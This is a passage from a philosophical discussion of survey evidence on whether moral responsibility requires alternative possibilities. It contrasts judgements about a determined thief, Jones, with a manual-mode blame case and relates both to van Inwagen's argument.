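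Critics can also say that people who hold Jones responsible are making a performance error, misapplying a concept they understand. Perhaps they are so annoyed about the theft that they forget he had no alternative. Kimbrough disputes this kind of explanation for judgements that responsibility is compatible with determinism. It also does not fit Cova's results well, because the people whose answers he analysed said in the same questionnaire that Jones could not have done anything else, so they had probably not forgotten it.

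The manual-mode result looks more like a mistake. Many participants might withdraw their extra blame if someone reminded them that the woman had no time to take over. A judgement is better evidence if people keep it after considering the facts that seem to count against it. By this standard, the judgement about Jones is stronger evidence than the one about the woman.

Survey evidence about Jones is not strong enough to settle whether responsibility requires alternatives, because it does not show which step is wrong in van Inwagen's argument that fault requires the ability to act otherwise. But it does mean that someone who accepts the argument cannot assume that ordinary people would accept its conclusion about Jones.
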